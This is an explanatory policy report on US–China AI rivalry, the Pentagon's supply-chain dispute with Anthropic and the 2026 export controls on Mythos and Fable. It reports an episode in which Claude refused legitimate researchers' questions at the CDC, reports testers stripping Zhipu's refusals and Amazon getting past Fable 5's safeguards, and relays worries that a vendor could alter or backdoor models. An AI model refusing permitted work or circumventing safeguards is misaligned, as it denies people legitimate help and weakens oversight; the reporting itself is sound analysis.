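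None of these replies addresses the use of false accounts. A developer could believe that anyone may learn from a model's answers and still have no good defence for lying about who is asking.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also looked at whether American companies had any option besides expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

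The inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen added the food delivery company DoorDash in July. They already had a view of the main charge, since the House Homeland Security Committee's letter to Airbnb (2026) refers to "large-scale theft" by Chinese laboratories. Over seven months they obtained documents, written answers, briefings and internal evaluations from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics, and consulted American frontier developers, whose models compete with the Chinese ones.

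Their first finding, that Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the United States but hard to track, is the best supported by public evidence. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs work to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

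The second finding is that companies choose these models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight model to match them. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in an independent ranking that the committees consulted. The chairmen also write that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. CAISI found a much smaller difference in the spring, when it compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more. The factor of 30 is therefore a poor guide to what a company would save by switching between models of similar ability. It also leaves out the flexibility of open weights, which GPT-5.4 mini does not offer.

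The chairmen rely heavily on the September advisory for their third finding, that much of China's apparent progress rests on American models. They also cite a Forbes report that American data companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories, though they present the figure as unconfirmed. If the figure is roughly right, Chinese developers get some of their American help through ordinary purchases.

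The fourth finding is that Beijing uses open models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has asked for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written of combining cheap exports with lasting ties to Chinese products. These texts are good evidence that Beijing wants influence, but weaker evidence that it directs what each company releases. Webster points to a July speech in which Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company could keep running the versions it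 had already downloaded, but would miss later improvements.

In their last finding, the chairmen warn that Chinese models are becoming more capable and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave. They cite researchers who found that some of these models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive in China. They also describe an experiment on the newest model from Zhipu, which the advisory calls Z.AI. For about $4,400, testers reduced the share of dangerous requests the model refused from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker breached several large financial institutions in South Korea in the autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

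Tom Uren, a columnist at Lawfare, found the section on risks to American companies "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may contain faults that tests miss. DoorDash told the committees that it treated a model's outputs as untrusted and checked model files before using them. The evidence about Zhipu is more serious, but it concerns the harm criminals could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Their removal does not make an American company that uses the model carefully less safe. Possible victims are at risk even if no American company uses it, since a ban on Chinese models in American offices would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading one.

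The chairmen also have a classified annex. The public can check the download figures, the three companies' accounts and many of the technical tests, but not any further evidence in the annex about Beijing's intentions or distillation.

### Huawei and the proposed bans

The chairmen begin by comparing Chinese open-weight models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect open-weight models to spread in the same way, and think they may be harder to remove because developers can adapt and rename them. Composer 2 is an example of a model adapted and renamed in this way.

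The comparison is less convincing on how hard the products are to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Models also differ from network switches maintained by a supplier, because a company can run the weights on its own computers, cut off from the internet, where the developer can't switch the model off or read what passes through it. The remaining risks are a flaw or bias from training and dependence on the developer for the next version.

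The chairmen's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the government. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that they would stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for such models. Smalley's (2026) *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* reports that companies would get an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a standard for recording a model's origin. The recommendations go further than current policy. An order made public in October excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, but by the middle of the month the administration had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

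The chairmen also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public compute, shared testing and "lawful access" to frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Such training would probably include distillation with the owner's permission. Uren would rather build an American alternative than merely obstruct Chinese models. An American model would help with dependence on China and with cost, but if it had strong hacking skills, it would be as easy to misuse as Zhipu's.

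Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, makes a competing family of models called Grok, so Cursor may have reasons other than security. In the parts of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that Cursor or the other two companies had broken the law. The chairmen accepted in their letter to DoorDash that companies may choose these models because they are capable, cheap and easy to adapt, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

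### How far behind

The House chairmen write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in some areas of national security. Estimates of the lag vary a good deal. They come from sources including the chairmen, CAISI, DeepSeek, Bessent, the research group Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

| Source and date of tests, where given | Lag behind American models | Measure |
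|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests in five fields |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | about 2 months | The same model on tests that DeepSeek chose |
| Bessent | 3 to 6 months | Chinese AI in general |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Open models |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Cyber skills only |
| House Homeland Security Committee, on a test reported in September 2026 | about 5 months | Zhipu's newest model compared with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in building cyberattacks |

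CAISI has explained its method in some detail. It treats models as students and test problems as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points means three times the odds of solving a problem. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points:

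3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93 per cent chance (odds of about 12.5 to 1) of solving a problem that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. The lag in months comes from comparing DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5, a model that performed about as well and that OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

The size of the lag varies widely by field. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition. On a test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78, and on hacking problems it scored 32 (estimated by CAISI from a sample of the problems) against 71. Anyone who tests mostly mathematics will therefore find a shorter lag than someone who tests mostly hacking, which helps to explain how DeepSeek could place the same model only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because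 CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which developers are less likely to have trained on.

The lag also depends on the date, because it shrinks when a Chinese company releases a better model and grows when an American company does. Epoch AI's figure covers open models, so it would miss a better Chinese model that was not open. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its comparison would leave out any lead American companies have in unreleased ones.

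The claim about Zhipu also departs from CAISI's method, because it compares Zhipu's model on only one skill with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. An American developer judged in September that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, made the more modest claim that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Five months is only slightly less than six, and matching a model from April does not show that Zhipu had matched the best American model in September. The chairmen have a stronger argument when they stress that anyone can download Zhipu's model, because criminals can use it regardless of which country is ahead.

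All these estimates put Chinese developers behind, but none gives the United States the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted by 2028. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would let American developers slow down. No one had a clear answer, she wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She thinks many people there are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's release and doubt any measurement that shows China behind.

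### Spies, insiders and the security of the laboratories

Distillation gives a rival a model's answers, but a spy inside a laboratory might get the model itself or the methods behind it. Anyone who copied a frontier model's trained parameters and had enough chips to run it could use its full capabilities without paying to train it, and the developer's lead in that model would be lost almost immediately.

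The best-known espionage case involves Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer (not the political scientist Jeffrey Ding). The Justice Department indicted him in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two Chinese companies, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. He took files on the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not a trained model. Because the chip controls stop China from buying the best chips, it has more reason to learn how to design its own and connect large numbers of them.

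If prosecutors are right that the Saudi engineer arrested in October 2026 bugged OpenAI's offices, neither chip controls nor blocks on distillation would have stopped him, and a company that watched only its Chinese employees would have missed him.

Cases like these strengthen the argument for giving the laboratories counterintelligence protection, as the government already does for defence contractors. Aschenbrenner wanted this in 2024, and both the Biden memorandum and Trump's AI Action Plan told agencies to help companies guard against spies. The House chairmen want agencies and companies to share more information about threats. Full protection would also include background checks on staff with access to a model's parameters, limits on devices and visitors, and regular FBI warnings about foreign agents.

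Such measures would be expensive for companies that rely on engineers from abroad. If a laboratory started to treat foreign birth as a warning sign, they would also work against the easier visas in Biden's memorandum. Strict secrecy could also make it harder for outside researchers to examine a model before its release. But a company cannot get its best model back once it is stolen, so a laboratory has good reason to accept some of these drawbacks.

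US officials are mostly concerned here with what a rival could take from American developers. They ask the companies to watch their staff and customers more closely, and offer them intelligence and protection in return. Kratsios has warned about copies without safeguards, but a capability that is dangerous in a Chinese copy is also present in the American original. A hostile user may not need a copy, and Chinese hackers have already used Claude itself. Better security would make the original harder to steal without settling who should be allowed to use it.

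## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the armed forces. In it he judged that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract to buy AI services. A supplier that signed such a contract could no longer forbid the military any use of its AI that the law allowed.

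Anthropic was already selling to the Pentagon on narrower terms. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, describes this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

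Under those terms, military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. It agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, each for a different reason.

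Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Language models sometimes give wrong answers, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That judgement applies to current models and could change with better ones.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people but never have had enough staff to combine them, which AI could do. Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than the user intended.

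Amodei said in a public statement on 26 February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier if it wanted one. By his account, Anthropic was only declining to sell its product for two purposes, as any company may.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

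The Pentagon's first argument concerns who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that authority over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). This argument is strongest on surveillance, because Americans elect Congress to fill any gaps in the law, and a company that fills them by contract is making policy without voters' consent.

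The second argument is about dependence. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, made a similar case in a memorandum of 2 March, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits.

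One of the two incidents Michael had in mind was a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials there that officials would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, that arrangement would be unworkable in combat, although it came from Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions.

The other incident concerned the 3 January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the Maduro raid and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The executive's question is weak evidence that Anthropic would switch off its product. Lin's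 order records no attempt to stop Claude's use, and Amodei had told officials before the Pentagon acted against the company that Anthropic did not object to it.

Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic bars its software from "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban that wide would handicap a military much more than the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing older terms, since Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the talks.

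### Ultimatum and designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence requires. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

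Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This ban would have applied even to an aircraft maker that used Claude only in its payroll department.

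Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reported, citing CNBC. An official can consider a supplier a long-term risk and still need its product in the meantime. But it is harder to see why Michael would want a new contract with a company he had described two days earlier as a "hostile party".

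### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, which is why there are two lawsuits. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The law allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. It addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise undermine it.

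The secretary must first consult procurement officials, then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The section does not let him bar a company from other agencies or forbid contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

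The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets executive agencies exclude a source from both prime contracts and subcontracts. Its definition of the risk is wider than the first law's, because it covers what "any person" might do and includes "manipulate" as well as "sabotage". An agency normally has to give the company notice and a chance to respond before acting, but it can postpone both in urgent cases. Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can review the agency's decision.

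Officials had little precedent for using either law in this way. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions on section 3252 referred to sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". According to CGTN, Anthropic was the first American company publicly designated a supply-chain risk. An earlier case could have stayed secret, because section 3252 allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses.

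### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, and it won the first ruling and lost the second. In San Francisco, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

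Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly everything. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not apply to a company that argues openly about contract terms. She found that Hegseth had asserted that no milder measures were available but had not shown that anyone had considered them. She also found that the risk assessment came from Michael, Anthropic's counterpart in the negotiations, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

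The evidence in the case did not support the technical claims in Michael's memorandum. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that this violated the First Amendment.

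On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, had no doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also relied on an episode in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at another agency. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem.

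The different wording of the statutes explains much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports him, because it implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. Michael's memorandum supports Lin, because he wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Government lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed.

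Judge Karen Henderson dissented, inferring from the verbs around "manipulate" that it meant deceptive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading gives a defence secretary a great deal of power, since every AI developer retrains its models and could in theory change how they behave. If that is enough to make a supplier a security risk, OpenAI and Google are security risks too, and the secretary can choose which of them to exclude.

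On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

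The FASCSA designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them for now. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude again, but it helps defence contractors less because the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) put it. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Investors seem to have thought the company could withstand the measures that remained. Its stock market listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

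### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei responded in a memo to his staff, later leaked, that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with officials was "safety theater".

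He was a competitor who had just lost a customer. One known term of the deal also has practical effects. The Cipher Brief reports that the military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or into equipment that troops carry. This rules out some autonomous weapons even without a clause forbidding them. It would not prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a weapon that stayed connected, and it does not limit surveillance, which would naturally run in a data centre.

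The court record contains little about the terms that Google, xAI or other developers accepted. In January, Hegseth instructed officials to put the "any lawful use" clause in all of these companies' contracts as well. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment "without any prior findings or process".

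### China in the arguments of both sides

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the ban. The Pentagon made its version of the China argument in the January strategy, where Hegseth put speed ahead of caution in pursuit of military dominance in AI. If an enemy's weapons can act without waiting for a person, an American supplier that forbids such weapons could leave American forces slower. That reasoning hardly applies to the surveillance of Americans, which would not help the United States keep pace with Chinese weapons.

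Amodei's position also reflects his fear of authoritarian states. In the January essay where he put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". Anthropic supports chip controls on China partly because it fears what Beijing's security services would do with better AI, so helping an American agency do similar things at home would be inconsistent.

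Anthropic's supporters made the more familiar argument that the ban hurts the United States in its competition with China. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which usually takes a hard line on Beijing, told The Cipher Brief that treating laboratories like Anthropic as supply-chain risks was "a strategic gift to Beijing". On 20 October, 17 former security officials urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, who as national security adviser had wanted the largest possible lead in chips. They warned that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI as it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic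 Fight* that the America First Policy Institute replied in November by citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Six weeks later he praised the company's new model Mythos as a "step function change in abilities" that would help keep America ahead of China. "It's very difficult to catch up," he said of such leaps, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. By then Lin had blocked the ban on civilian use, but the Pentagon's FASCSA designation was in force.

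Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". Treating it separately makes some sense, because an agency that uses a model to repair its networks doesn't run into Anthropic's limits on weapons or surveillance. But Michael had also warned in his memorandum of "hidden biases or backdoors" in the company's models, which would matter at least as much on a network as on a battlefield. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had nevertheless begun to deploy Mythos, according to April news reports cited in Lin's order.

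## Government limits on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, were to use it to repair their own systems before others had a comparable model. The NSA wanted Mythos for its hacking ability, which other officials feared. They worried about what anyone who got hold of the model could do with it, whereas the Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic was over what the company refused to do.

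### The British tests and the American banks

The UK AI Security Institute set Mythos Preview a simulated attack on a computer network that takes 32 steps from start to finish. In April the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May it did so in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the model's chance of getting a single step right would have been:

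April: 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

May: 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

Real steps differ in difficulty, but the arithmetic helps explain why long attacks can become feasible quite suddenly. Raising the reliability of each step by about two percentage points is enough to double the number of completed attacks.

Ten attempts is a small sample, however. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about an 18 per cent chance of a rise this large even if the model had not improved. The April score alone was alarming, because an attacker can try again. Someone who succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, assuming no defender notices the failures. On a real network, a defender might.

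Banks have particular reason to worry about such a model because they depend on shared payment systems, and a break-in at one place can stop business at many others. This concern was the background to Bessent's April meeting with the Fed chair and the heads of the largest banks. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about what advanced AI meant for cyber security. That same month, American controls cut the other four countries off from Anthropic's newest models.

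### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, but the White House abruptly cancelled the event after inviting AI executives. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order specifies 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

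*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the NSA a central role. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to early partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

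Unlike Biden's 2024 memorandum, Trump's order calls for tests of cyber skills only. It also moves the main decision from a civilian testing body to an intelligence agency that can keep its results secret. The Treasury gained a role too, leading a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find software flaws, check them and distribute fixes, the kind of help the banks needed.

A company that declines to take part faces no stated penalty. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But that sentence only limits what officials may do under that section. The order does not change the powers that other laws give departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

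### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defence. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before the release.

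On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give Mythos or Fable to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain how those services would get the models or what they would do with them.

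Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for everyone. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to Fable 5 as well.

Officials had acted on a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic first said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company said it had repeated the test on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could write the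 same demonstration code.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon report revealed a flaw in the safeguards that posed little danger. But Anthropic did the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in resuming sales. The Commerce Department has not published the evidence it relied on. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that companies besides Amazon had warned officials, so the officials may have known of more than the one case Anthropic describes.

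More than 80 cyber security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether comparable models, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted, whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing an order, and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

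### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic could now supply the model without a licence to more than 100 American institutions on an attached list, to those institutions' foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that officials had also assessed "diversion risks". Semafor reported that Washington had worried about an earlier Mythos partner, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, that it considered too close to China.

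The letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

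As part of the arrangement, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said its staff would help the government's testers, and it offered computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse. These promises resemble the voluntary scheme in Trump's order, but Anthropic made them while the government was blocking two of its products.

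Anthropic trained a new classifier to close the gap Amazon had found, and says it stops the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending networks.

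Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Sobhan reported that some European politicians saw Washington's power to switch off a model as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Subscribers could use Fable 5 again the next morning, so either Ratcliffe's comparison exaggerated the danger or the government was very confident in a classifier less than three weeks old.

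OpenAI's experience suggests that the June letter was not another punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had led to a government blacklisting only months before. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government, yet the White House asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI did so on the same day that Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, but said that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic was still treated much more harshly, since it got an order backed by penalties after its product was on sale, while OpenAI got a request beforehand.

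### Using an export rule on an American product

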